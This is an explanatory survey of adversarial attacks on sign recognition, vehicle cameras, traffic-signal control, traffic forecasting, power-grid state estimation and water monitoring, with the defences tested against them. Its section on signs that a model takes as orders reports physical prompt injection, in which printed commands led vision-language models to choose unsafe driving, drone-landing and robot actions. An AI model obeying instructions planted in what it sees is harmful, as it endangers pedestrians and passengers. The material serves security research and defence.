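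The researchers computed the sticker design using many photographs and viewpoints, as attackers do for a printed patch. To place the stickers, they first let the program alter any part of the sign, with a penalty for changing many pixels. This showed which areas were most vulnerable. They then recomputed the changes within those areas, using shapes that looked like graffiti.

The stationary tests used 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away. For the moving tests, the researchers mounted a phone on a car, drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame. In the percentages below, an attack counts as successful only if the classifier read the sign as the speed limit the researchers had chosen.

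| Attack on the stop sign | Stationary pictures | Frames from the moving car |
|---|---|---|
| Altered poster over the whole sign, American classifier | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers shaped like written graffiti, American classifier | 66.7% | not reported |
| Black and white stickers, American classifier | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers, German classifier | 80% | 87.5% |

All of these are wrong labels. The car carried the phone, but nothing connected the classifier to the brakes.

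The researchers also cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. When they used random crops that kept most of the sign, the stickers produced the chosen label about 70% of the time on the American classifier and 60% on the German one, though other wrong labels were common. A vehicle's detector must first find the sign in a full street scene, but Eykholt and colleagues did not test detectors in this study. Lu and colleagues did, and reported in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) that the stickers failed. Eykholt's group soon extended the method to a YOLO detector.

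The method still works on newer classifiers. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers stuck two printed bars, covering about 19% of the surface, on a real 35 mph sign. Four standard networks labelled it correctly in only 6 of 16 cases, although they had designed the bars using other models. The test used only four photographs, all taken from less than five metres away. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) describes causing wrong labels with an infrared display instead of visible stickers. Some cameras pick up the infrared light, but people can't see it.

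### What happened when researchers tried commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign reader in real driving. The signs caused a complete recognition system to make wrong decisions, but results from one car are weak evidence about others.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They studied hiding attacks, which try to stop a car from detecting a sign at all. They chose the three published methods that had already transferred between models in physical tests: a detector version of the Eykholt stickers (RP2) and two later methods, SIB and FTE. None of the original teams had released their code, so Wang's team rebuilt all three methods.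 They prepared each one on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN.

The researchers tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They list five candidates, including the Tesla Model 3 and Toyota Camry, but don't say which four they used, to protect the manufacturers. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which gave five pairings of car and sign and 30 test combinations. The researchers drove each car past the sign three times per combination, at 5 mph, in sunlight on the roof of a car park. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

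Two of the 30 combinations worked (6.67%), whereas the original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6%. Both hid the stop sign from the same car and worked in all three runs. Each was a recognition error. Wang and colleagues did not test whether any car would have failed to brake, and a driver looking at the road could still see the sign.

UC Irvine (2025) was less careful in its publicity, announcing that such attacks can hide signs from some vehicles and make nonexistent signs appear to others. It said possible results included speeding and emergency braking. The commercial tests covered only hiding signs and did not measure speeding or braking.

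### How a car's memory of signs changes the odds

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars resisted the attacks because they store detected signs in memory. To test this, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute, and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking drops an object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location.

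Suppose a car has m separate chances to recognise a sign as it approaches, and an attack succeeds at each with probability x. If the chances are independent, then

probability of hiding a real sign = xᵐ

probability of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

If an attack has a 50% chance of fooling the vehicle on each of five independent attempts, hiding a sign succeeds about 3% of the time because all five attempts must work. Faking a sign succeeds about 97% of the time because only one must work.

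Wang and colleagues used a more detailed version of these formulas to reassess the three hiding methods. The last two columns below come from outdoor tests in which the attacker knew the model.

| Method | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that worked on commercial cars | Average success per frame | Estimated success against a car with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
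| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

Memory can't be the whole explanation. The one car that showed no sign of memory resisted all six attacks it faced, while the car that failed to detect the stop sign did have memory. Attacks may also have failed because the commercial models differ too much from the surrogates. The formulas also assume independence, which is as doubtful here as it is for repeated pictures of a number plate.

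A car that remembers signs may also recognise one too late. RP2 hid the stop sign in almost every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Wang and colleagues count that as a failed attack because the car registers the sign before passing it. But at 30 mph a car covers ten metres in three-quarters of a second, which is not enough time to stop. Late recognition of a speed limit sign does much less harm, because the limit applies only from the sign onwards.

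### Pulsed light against high-dynamic-range cameras

An attacker can also corrupt the camera's image without altering the sign. Many cameras use high dynamic range (HDR) processing to capture scenes with both bright and dark areas. They take several exposures in quick succession, short ones for the bright areas and long ones for the shadows, and merge them into one image. This works only if the lighting stays the same across all the exposures.

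Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, break that condition with a flashing light, in an attack they call FLASH. The extra light in each exposure is

light added = strength of the light at the camera × time for which the pulses overlap that exposure

The attacker flashes a light 120 times a second, a multiple of the common frame rates of 24, 30, 60 and 120. One cited image sensor takes a long exposure of 43 milliseconds and a short one of 0.043 milliseconds. The long exposure would take in about five pulses, while the short one could fall between two of them. The software that merges the exposures then gets conflicting images, and its corrections can make the final image darker even though the attacker has added light. The attacker doesn't need to know the camera's software or synchronise exactly with its shutter.

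Domeke and colleagues tested seven cameras indoors in dim light, with a 2-watt light source two metres away. They compared the results with those from steady light and from flashes at random frequencies. The table shows how many frames were at least 80% darker than under each of these two conditions.

| Camera | Against steady light | Against random flashing | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% | Picture intermittently goes dark |
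| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% | Whole picture goes dark |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 8.0% | Brighter than in steady light, with some dark frames |
| Raspberry Pi AI Camera | 0% | 0% | Brighter |
| Kodak PixPro FZ45 | 0% | 0% | Brighter than in steady light |
| onn Indoor Camera | 0% | 0% | Loss of contrast in places |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera, without HDR | 1.0% | 6.3% | Mixed |

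These percentages are easy to misread because both comparison conditions add light to a dark scene. The Wyze security camera's median brightness was 11.2 with no added light, 68.2 in steady light and 9.0 under attack, so the attack left the typical frame only slightly darker than the unlit room. The Wyze also switched on its own spotlight or infrared lamp in all ten attack trials and in none of the 20 comparison trials, which is better evidence that the timing of the light matters. The camera without HDR also lost at least half its brightness in over a quarter of frames, so flashing disrupts more than HDR's merging step.

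The eighth device was a comma 3X, a windscreen unit that runs the driver-assistance software OpenPilot. The researchers parked a car outdoors and put the light three metres in front of the camera. In 23% of frames, the area around a traffic cone became at least 50% darker, and its contrast with the background fell by up to 90.8%. A pedestrian instead became brighter and was surrounded by glare. OpenPilot normally displayed a green path when the road was clear and a red one when something blocked it, but under attack it displayed neither. This was a wrong output from the whole system, but the car was stationary, and Domeke and colleagues do not claim that its planning or control failed.

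In simulation, the attack's effect dropped sharply beyond about ten metres, and in daylight it stayed below about 8% even at the closest range. At present, the attack looks more like a way to disturb a nearby camera at night than a threat to passing traffic.

### Signs that a model takes as orders

Some experimental vehicles and drones use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. Because the model can read, an attacker can give it written instructions. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) traces the weakness to work on CLIP, an earlier model linking images to text, which labelled an object according to a handwritten note stuck to it. A later benchmark of 99 models found that misleading text lowered their accuracy by 26% on average. The text caused wrong labels in these studies, but it can also change decisions when the model chooses what the vehicle or drone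 does.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) search for signs with written commands that fool a target model. A language model generates short commands, and a program pastes each one into pictures of the scene, queries the target model and records which commands worked. A second search tries combinations of wording and colour, keeps the best, and tests similar ones. The attacker needs the target's answers and the operator's standing instructions to it, but not its parameters.

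On pictures not used in the search, the signs made GPT-4o, a model from 2024, give the attacker's chosen answer in 82% of driving tests, 91% of tests in which a drone had to find a police car, and 71% of emergency-landing tests. In one driving scene, the model changed its command from braking to turning left while pedestrians were crossing. These tests measured only decisions on still pictures, but Burbano and colleagues also ran the landing task in a flight simulator, where the drone moved. Without the attack, the drone always chose the safer roof. A sign reading "Safe to land" on the hazardous roof diverted it there in 92% of runs.

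In another test, a second robot blocked a small robot car's path. When the researchers put a printed sign on the obstacle, GPT-4o gave the command to proceed in 88% of cases, compared with 4% without a sign. For InternVL, an open model, the figures were 54% and 17%. One GPT-4o answer mentioned a possible collision but still gave the command to proceed because the sign suggested that it was safe. The researchers scored commands given in response to photographs, so the percentages are rates of wrong decisions, not crashes.

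A written order works through its meaning, unlike a computed patch, whose shapes and colours mean nothing to a person. Passers-by can therefore read the order too, unless it is in a language they don't know. Orders in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English also worked. Appearance still matters. In the landing test, well-chosen words succeeded 25.5% of the time in plain black and white and 72.75% of the time in optimised colours. Poorly chosen words in optimised colours succeeded 6.3% of the time.

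Burbano and colleagues also tried a conventional patch on the landing task. It succeeded 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the picture and 40% when it covered 64%. They ran this test on a different model, LLaVA, so the results don't show exactly how much better the written signs are.

Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, test an attacker with even fewer advantages, who chooses the words in advance without querying the deployed system or knowing what its user will ask. Across ten models, they report success rates of 70% to 98% in simulation, and over 80% with printed text and a camera on a real ground vehicle. These rates measure wrong answers and plans in the model's output. They also note that such models are still too slow for most safety-critical control in cars, where the models mainly describe and explain the scene.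 *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) concerns a different attack, in which text in a scene makes a robot's model reason for too long and respond late.

### What maps, repeated frames and other sensors can catch

A map that records a permanent stop sign could help a vehicle detect that someone has hidden the sign, and could cast doubt on a sign that it doesn't show. Maps didn't affect the results of Wang and colleagues, because no map contained their temporary signs. They also found no evidence that the brands they tested combine camera readings with maps. Maps are least useful at roadworks and accidents, where the temporary sign is right and the map is out of date.

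Checking several frames helps only if the attack fails in enough of them. Eykholt and colleagues expected vehicles to take a majority vote over several frames, but their stickers fooled the system in 84.8% of frames in one test with a moving vehicle, so they would have defeated the vote too. A car that remembers a sign after detecting it once is better protected against attacks that hide signs, but more exposed to false signs. HDR cameras could similarly compare exposures. Domeke and colleagues built a filter that discards an exposure whose brightness doesn't fit, and it caught all 756 corrupted cases in a simulated test. However, they corrupted only the long exposure, and the prototype took 109 milliseconds per image, which is too slow for video at 24 frames a second.

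Radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, are unaffected by a flashing torch or a printed command. They could still detect an obstacle when the camera picture goes dark or a sign carries a command to proceed, but they can't read a speed limit or see the colour of a traffic light. Domeke and colleagues add that a system may keep relying on a corrupted picture if the camera reports no fault.

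Ignoring all written text would stop the attacks by Burbano and Ling, but it would also make a vehicle ignore people who direct traffic with signs. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) tests both sides of this problem on edited street photographs. An unprotected model wrongly turned right because of an advertisement, and wrongly drove past a "Road Closed" sign when its user had told it to go forward. With the proposed remedy, which compares the text with the rest of the scene, the system stopped at the closed road. In a drone-landing test, it rejected a misleading sign because there were people on the roof.

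## Can false readings mislead traffic lights, power grids and water systems?

Traffic-light controllers, power control rooms and water utilities work mostly from numbers, such as queue lengths, line flows and tank levels. Changing those numbers before a model receives them is an evasion attack, as is putting stickers on a stop sign. The attacker is limited by which numbers they can send and whether those numbers are consistent with the operator's other measurements. A false queue length of 20 looks no stranger than one of 2, and hardly anyone looks at a single reading, so the change doesn't have to look harmless to passers-by as a sticker does.

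A car can report a false position by radio, but it can't delete other cars' reports. An intruder at a pumping station can change that station's pressure reading, but the flow meter in the next street still records the true flow. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) add in *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* that physical laws and the layout of a power grid further limit the attacker's choices, and that an attack must get past both the human operator and the automatic detector.

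### A fake queue at a junction in Cologne

Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, measured how much such limits matter. They simulated a real four-way junction in Cologne, with a controller trained by reinforcement learning. For each of eight lanes, the controller receives the length of the queue and the waiting time of the car at the front, which vehicles supply by radio. Every ten seconds it picks one of eight combinations of green lights that don't conflict. Without an attack, the average wait was 5.3 seconds.

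The attacker controls the reports from one approach, the northern one, and can add imaginary cars to the queues on its two lanes. In the main comparison, the cap is ten cars per lane. The attacker can't remove real cars, change the reports from other approaches or read the controller's parameters. It sees the traffic on its own approach and which combination of lights the controller has chosen. The attack works as follows:

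1. The attacker records the traffic on its own approach together with the controller's choices.
2. It trains a surrogate on these records to predict the next choice.
3. Before each decision, it takes gradient steps on the surrogate to find the extra cars that make the controller's normal choice least likely.
4. It adds those cars to its report.

The surrogate predicted 79% of the controller's choices correctly. A surrogate trained on reports from all four approaches predicted 99%, but it hardly improved the attack. The table shows average waits with a cap of ten cars per lane. The two rows in which the attacker knows the parameters come from a separate set of runs, where the ordinary surrogate attack produced an average wait of 16.4 seconds.

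| Attack | What the attacker knows | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 5.3 s |
| Adding a random number of cars | Nothing | 9.8 s |
| Surrogate | Traffic on its own approach, and the lights | 15.4 s |
| Surrogate | Traffic on all approaches, and the lights | 16.7 s |
| Always reporting the maximum | Nothing | 17.5 s |
| Gradients of the controller itself, same limits | The controller's parameters | 17.0 s |
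| Gradients of the controller itself, free to change any of the 16 numbers up or down | The controller's parameters | 56.4 s |

Knowledge adds so little because the limits leave the attacker almost nothing to decide. There are only two numbers to change, and they can only go up, so any method that pushes them up soon reaches the cap. With a photograph, an attacker has to decide whether to brighten or darken each of thousands of pixels, and wrong guesses cancel right ones. Random inflation did worse because it often stayed below the cap. With a cap of 20 cars, it produced a wait of 16.2 seconds, close to the surrogate's result with a cap of ten, which is about what one would expect if random reports average half the maximum. Gradients help only the attacker in the last row, who can change every number in either direction, which no roadside attacker could do.

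The surrogate does let an attacker be more selective. With it, the attacker altered 77% of the reports, whereas an attacker who always claims the maximum alters all of them. But another method, which altered reports only when the surrogate rated a decision as close, acted 4% of the time and had no effect on the average wait. An attacker can also use the surrogate for different aims, such as delaying everyone or winning green time for their own approach. In practice these two aims overlap, because every form of inflation led the controller to give the falsely crowded approach more green time, which put most of the delay on the other approaches. With the surrogate, waits on the other approaches rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds, while waits on the attacker's own fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds. Sabotage seems a likelier motive than self-interest, since the attacker's own approach gained only half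 a second.

On a fixed timetable, the same simulated junction had an average wait of 38.9 seconds. The learned controller did better than that even when the surrogate attack added 20 imaginary cars per lane, which raised its average wait to 27.2 seconds. Switching off adaptive control in response to this attack would therefore have made waits longer, although a better-tuned timetable might narrow the gap. The controller in the main tests was also easier to disrupt than most. Saleh and colleagues trained five more controllers in the same way, and the ten-car attack raised their average wait from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds.

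The attack requires little knowledge but considerable access. A cap of ten imaginary cars per lane allows up to 20 in total, and Saleh and colleagues do not claim that one properly identified vehicle could pass for that many. The attacker would need either a set of false identities or control of the device that adds up the reports for that approach.

### One parked car against a US signal system

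*Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack on a different system, the Intelligent Traffic Signal System (I-SIG), that needed only one vehicle with a valid identity. I-SIG, which the US Department of Transportation sponsored, plans the lights using the position and speed that equipped cars broadcast. In tests on real roads in Anthem, Arizona, and Palo Alto, California, it had cut total delay by 26.6%. I-SIG uses a conventional planning algorithm, not a trained model, so the attack falls outside adversarial machine learning in the strict sense, but it shows that replacing a learned controller with a hand-written one would not remove the weakness.

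The attacker parks near the junction, such as at a petrol station, and sends correctly signed messages with a false position and speed. Other cars broadcast openly, so the attacker can run the junction's planning algorithm on a laptop, test several false messages and send the one that causes the most delay.

An attacker can pose as a car that will arrive very late. The roadside computer has only a few seconds to plan, so by default I-SIG plans only two stages ahead. Each lane then gets one green period in the plan, and the algorithm extends it to serve the last car, which keeps everyone else waiting. In simulated traffic, this raised total delay by as much as 68.1% and made traffic flow 23.4% worse than without I-SIG.

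The other false report works during the many years when only some cars have radios. When fewer than 95% of cars have them, I-SIG estimates how many cars without radios are queuing. It finds the stopped car furthest from the junction, assumes that the lane is full up to that point, and allows 6.56 metres for each vehicle. If an attacker sends a single message claiming to be stopped at the far end of an empty 300-metre lane, I-SIG therefore estimates a queue of about 45 cars.

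Chen and colleagues then simulated a real junction near the University of Michigan, using traffic counts from an hour of video. The table shows how much one attacking car increased total delay. In the simulations with five-stage planning, the researchers used the false queue whenever some cars lacked radios.

| Cars with radios | Default planning, two stages ahead | Planning five stages ahead |
|---|---|---|
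| 100% | 66.7% | 4.8% |
| 75% | 61.7% | 181.6% |
| 50% | 64.2% | 193.3% |
| 25% | 46.2% | 133.2% |

Once every car has a radio, a faster roadside computer that could plan five stages ahead would almost solve the problem. While some cars still lack one, it would make the problem much worse, because the planner can keep delaying real cars to let imaginary ones through. In one run, left-turn queues spilled over and blocked the neighbouring lanes. About 22% of the vehicles that arrived during the jam took more than seven minutes to make a trip that normally takes half a minute.

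The researchers say on their project page, *Congestion Attack on CV-based Traffic Signal Control*, that they tested the attack only in simulation because they could not bring hundreds of real cars to a junction. Their attacker also has to know the planning method and its settings. Huang, Wong and colleagues (2020) dropped that assumption in *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks*, where the attacker learns I-SIG's control logic with a surrogate model.

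### False jams in traffic forecasts

Traffic-forecasting models usually treat the road network as a graph that links each sensor to its neighbours. This makes forecasts more accurate, but it also lets a false reading affect predictions for roads whose own sensors are accurate.

Early attacks aimed to make traffic forecasts worse across a whole city. In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models*, Liu, Liu and Jiang (2022) altered readings from 10% of the sensors, choosing the most influential ones again at each time step, and raised the average error from about 2 to 6.1 miles per hour. In the 325-sensor San Francisco Bay Area network they used, an attacker would have to tamper with more than 30 sensors at once and keep changing which ones.

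Zhang (2026), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, considers a more plausible aim, which is to make one route look congested. The attacker falsifies readings from five connected sensors and their immediate neighbours. Instead of keeping each change small, the attacker makes the false readings look like a real traffic jam, by choosing values that

make (gap between the forecast and an invented jam) + (total size of the changes) + (disagreement with neighbouring sensors) + (abruptness over time) as small as possible

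with a weight on each term. In one example on a Bay Area motorway, cars were doing about 68 mph and the false readings fell only to 58.6, which looks like the start of ordinary congestion. The model nevertheless predicted a jam at 31 mph. At that speed, a five-mile stretch takes almost ten minutes instead of four and a half, enough for a navigation service to send drivers elsewhere. The average error for the whole network barely changed, so an operator who monitored only that figure would miss the attack.

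The standard defense is adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data. Training on older attacks, which make small changes at each sensor, gave models almost no protection and sometimes left them doing worse than undefended ones. Training on the realistic attack helped more. Zhang improved on this by adding a detector that compares each sensor with those upstream and downstream and passes its results to the forecasting model. Adversarial training with the detector beat adversarial training alone in 13 of 15 pairings of model and dataset.

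That count overstates how well the defence works. For one widely used model, Graph WaveNet, the normal error on the Bay Area route is 1.9 mph. The attack raised it to 41.1 mph without a defence and to 11.9 mph with the best one. On Los Angeles data, the attack raised the error from 4.0 mph to 30.5 mph without a defence and to 26.6 mph with the best one, so the defence helped very little. The detector did distinguish attacks from ordinary slow traffic, raising no alarms on the slowest quarter of the genuine data. A sudden crash is harder to distinguish from an attack than a slow rush hour is, and Zhang accepts that the detector might flag a real event that resembles an attack.

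These figures assume that the attacker knows the model. Attacks prepared on a surrogate model with a different design still increased the error, but by less. As in Cologne, detailed knowledge helped little in choosing which sensors to attack. Picking those with the most connections on the public road map did the most damage in three of four comparisons, and random choice did the most in the fourth. Reaching the sensors is harder. Zhang cites laboratory research suggesting that electromagnetic interference can make an induction loop, the wire coil under the road that detects passing metal, register a false vehicle or miss a real one without physical contact. An attacker would have to do this at several sites at once.

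### Ninety-nine phones in a handcart

In 2020, the artist Simon Weckert published a video of himself pulling a handcart full of smartphones through Berlin while Google Maps showed the nearly empty street as congested. He created the false jam without tampering with a sensor. According to *Google Maps Hacks* (Ahlert, 2020), the work turned a green street red on the map, which can send drivers another way.

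In an interview for Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020), Weckert said he had noticed the effect at a May Day demonstration, where Google Maps showed a huge jam on a street full of people but no cars. He spent over a year borrowing and renting 99 Android phones, each with its own Google account and SIM card, and set them all to navigate. Other people have since repeated this, in one case with only 20 phones.

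This is the only attack in this section carried out on a live service. The only evidence for it is a video and Weckert's own account, and nobody measured how many drivers changed route. Weckert has kept the date secret so that Google can't trace the accounts he used. Google did not dispute the result.

Strictly speaking, the phones' readings were accurate, since they came from real devices moving along that street at walking pace. The mistake was to assume that each slow phone was in a slow car. Weckert needed only enough phones, with no knowledge of Google's model, and today he would probably need fewer than he used.

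### False data that passes a power grid's check

A grid operator can't measure everything, so software combines the available readings into a best estimate of the state of the network. Because the readings overlap, the software can also check them against each other. Suppose three meters measure x, x and 2x, and the true value of x is 10, so they should read 10, 10 and 20. If an attacker raises the first reading to 13, the best-fitting value of x becomes 10.5, and the readings differ from what that value predicts by 2.5, −0.5 and −1. This mismatch triggers an alarm. If the attacker instead changes the readings to 13, 13 and 26, they agree perfectly, so the software estimates x as 13 and raises no alarm.

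Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that this works for a grid of any size in the simplified linear model that engineers often use. Let z be the list of meter readings, x the unknown state and e the small measurement errors. The matrix H, which depends on the layout and electrical properties of the lines, connects them:

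z = Hx + e

The software calculates the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best, and raises an alarm if the remaining mismatch exceeds a threshold τ:

alarm if ‖z − Hx̂‖ > τ

The attacker picks any error c to introduce into the estimate and adds a = Hc to the readings. These additions look exactly like the effect of a real change c in the grid, so the estimate becomes x̂ + c. The new mismatch is

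(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the same as before. If the honest readings passed the check, the false ones pass too, however large c is.

In the three-meter example, the attacker had to control every meter. In a real grid, each quantity affects only nearby meters, so most entries of Hc can be zero. On a standard test grid with 300 connection points (buses) and 1,122 meters, an attacker could usually shift one chosen quantity by tampering with ten meters. With m meters and n unknown quantities, an attacker who controls any m − n + 1 meters can always find some false data that passes.

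The attack requires considerable access. The attacker must know H, which changes with maintenance and breakdowns, and power companies normally keep it inside their control centres. Many of the meters are in guarded substations. Liu, Ning and Reiter also point out that experienced operators might notice something odd, and that the linear model becomes inaccurate for large grids. They tested the attack only in simulation.

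### Learned detectors for the grid

Researchers have since trained models to recognise false data that the older check misses, and others have attacked those models. Islam, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*, describe an attack that requires no knowledge of H, no map of the grid and no access to the detector. The attacker records readings from the meters it controls and fits a simple regression to learn how power and voltage move together. A generator network then produces false readings, and a second network, trained to tell them from real ones, helps the generator make them look more natural.

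The researchers tested the attack on a simulated 300-bus grid, using a year of hourly demand data from PJM, a US regional grid operator. It evaded ten machine-learning detectors 84.28% of the time on average, and two conventional checks 83.45% and 86.02% of the time, while distorting the control centre's estimate of where demand lay by 22.31%. The best rival attack scored less than a third as well on a measure that combines stealth with impact. These figures are averages over four cases, in which the attacker controls 10%, 30%, 60% or all of the sensors, so they don't show how well the attack would work for an outsider who had broken into only a tenth of them. The attacker no longer needs the grid's plans, but still has to read and rewrite live measurements at many sites.

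A learned detector can also perform badly against data built to satisfy the equation above. In *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026), a detector for a small 14-bus test grid had a macro-F1 score of 0.97 on ordinary data, where 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.33 under an attack restricted to physically possible states. When some of the grid's lines were unmetered, the detector caught only 26% of the attacks. Training on physically possible attacks raised that to 53% but slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary data.

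### Electricity theft and demand forecasts

Someone who wants to steal electricity needs far less access, since the meter is in their own home. The thief has to keep the reported use low without alerting the utility's theft-detection model. For readings r₁ to r₄₈ covering the half-hours of a day, the thief looks for values that

make r₁ + r₂ + … + r₄₈ as small as possible, while each reading is at least zero and the detector's theft score stays below its threshold

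The thief's search for false readings resembles the search for an adversarial image, except that the changes may be large as long as the resulting day of readings looks like a thrifty household's. *SearchFromFree* (2020) and *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning-based Energy Theft Detection in AMI* (2020) both study such attacks. To solve the problem exactly, the thief would need the detector's score, which utilities don't show their customers. A cautious thief could instead copy the pattern of a small, honest household and hope that the detector accepts it.

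A utility can check for electricity theft cheaply by metering the transformer that serves a street and comparing its output with the total of the household readings. If the transformer delivered 75 kilowatt-hours and the homes reported 60, then 15 are unaccounted for, even if each home's readings look normal. Losses in the wires and faulty meters also cause gaps, and the comparison doesn't identify the thief.

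False data can also distort demand forecasts, as in the load-forecasting study that Ahmad and colleagues describe. Falsifying a whole district's consumption would mean changing thousands of meters or breaking into the utility's database. A weather feed may be an easier target because it comes from outside the utility, and forecasts of the next day's demand depend heavily on temperature. But the utility can compare several weather services, and it can track actual electricity use as the day goes on.

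### Hiding an attack on a water system

In a water network, false readings are most useful for hiding other tampering. In a concealment attack, an intruder who has taken control of a pump might drain a tank while sending normal-looking water levels to the control room to keep the alarm from sounding.

Water has to go somewhere, which makes this harder than it sounds. For a tank with straight sides,

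change in level = (inflow − outflow) × time ÷ area of the tank

Suppose the tank has an area of 500 square metres, with 100 cubic metres of water flowing in each hour and 150 flowing out. The level drops by 10 centimetres an hour. If the attacker reports a steady level but leaves the flow meters alone, the readings show 50 cubic metres an hour leaving the tank with no source. Changing the outflow reading to 100 fixes the balance at the tank, but then the meters further along the pipe show more water than the tank seems to supply. The attacker has to falsify those readings too, and so on until reaching a part of the network with no meters.

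A learned anomaly detector applies the same idea without anyone writing out the equations. During normal operation, it learns to reconstruct each reading from all the others. It raises an alarm if

average over all sensors of (reading − reconstruction)² > threshold

An attacker who has the detector's parameters could use gradients to work out how to change the sensor readings they control so that this average falls below the threshold. Without the parameters, an attacker could replay readings from a normal day, but if the replay covers only some of the sensors, those readings may conflict with the rest and trigger the alarm. Because demand for water varies from day to day, a utility that wants few false alarms has to set the threshold high enough to tolerate some mismatch, which can let a slow leak or a gradual change go undetected.

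The grid results make it plausible that attackers could also evade detection in water systems, because learned detectors in both judge whether readings fit together. The grid percentages don't carry over to water systems, where the number and position of the sensors determine how many readings an attacker must change. Tanks also give operators time. In the example above, a tank with three metres of water would take 30 hours to empty, which is long enough for someone to drive out and inspect it.

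### What signatures, plausibility checks and extra sensors miss

A digital signature proves which device sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the contents are true. The US transport department's certificate system requires vehicles to sign their messages, and the car that jams I-SIG signs its messages correctly. Weckert's phones also had genuine accounts. Signatures still help by limiting how many vehicles one attacker can impersonate. They would make the Cologne attack harder, since 20 imaginary cars would need 20 certificates unless the attacker had taken over the device that counts them. They do not help against the false queue in I-SIG, because the attacker supplies only one car and the city's own software adds the other 44.

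Plausibility checks examine the content of the readings. Saleh and colleagues suggest limits on how fast a queue can grow and comparisons between approaches, but leave testing these to later work. A growth limit would catch ten cars that appear in the same second, but not an attacker who adds one every few seconds and reaches the same total within a minute or two. The mismatch test in power grids is also a plausibility check, and an attacker who knows H can pass it without weakening the attack. Plausibility checks are stronger when the attacker can't reach the neighbouring sensors, because any falsification must then be small enough to agree with the true readings around it.

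Independent sensors can supply those true readings. In *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, Shen, Wan and colleagues use roadside cameras and laser scanners to check what cars report to I-SIG. Traffic cameras detect vehicles reliably only up to about 100 metres away, but the radios work beyond 300, and the most damaging false reports place cars at the far end of that range. So the detector starts from cars that the cameras have confirmed and works outwards, using a standard formula for how drivers follow the car in front to estimate the position of each car beyond the cameras' view. It compares these estimates with the reported positions, then reruns the signal plan without the most suspicious cars to find out whether any of them was causing the delay.

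In simulation, the detector caught at least 95% of attacks with a false-positive rate of at most 7%, and it made no mistakes when every car had a radio. To work live, it has to wait about six seconds for more cars to come into view, which is acceptable because the jams take about 18 minutes to build up. A 7% false-positive rate would be a bigger problem if the city responded to alarms by cancelling drivers' certificates. An attacker could also fake a car that obeys the driving formula, though this would presumably cause less delay.

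If a power utility secures a set of meters that can determine the grid's whole state by themselves, any false data that leaves those meters unchanged must have c = 0, and so has no effect on the estimate. This takes at least n secure meters in the right places, one for each unknown quantity, which means hundreds of sites on a large grid. The meters must also be independent in practice. Two meters that send their readings through the same unprotected gateway count as one, because an intruder there can change both.

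## Which defences against evasion hold when the attacker knows them?

Images, unlike power-grid readings, have no physical balance to check, so camera defences change the model or clean up the image before the model receives it. Most published defences of this kind have failed against attackers who took them into account. Adversarial training has partly held up, and certified defences hold within narrow, provable limits.

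### Training on attacked pictures

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the loss small on each photograph as the camera took it. Adversarial training prepares the model for the worst change an attacker could make within the budget ε. It looks for the θ that

makes the average of [ the largest L(θ, x + δ, y) for any δ of size at most ε ] as small as possible

The bracketed part is the attacker's problem, and the rest is the developer's. For each batch of photographs, the training program runs several steps of projected gradient descent to find a damaging δ, then adjusts θ so that the model gives the right answer on the altered photographs. It recomputes δ every round because old values lose their effect as the model learns.

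Training with ten attack steps per photograph takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training, because each round needs eleven gradient computations instead of one. The finished model runs as fast as an ordinary model of the same size.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended models. They test each one with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and report its robust accuracy, the share of test pictures it still labels correctly under attack. The newest models in the ranking date from 2024.

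| Test pictures | Change allowed per pixel | Model | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, tiny pictures in 10 classes | 8/255 | Ordinary | 94.78% | 0% |
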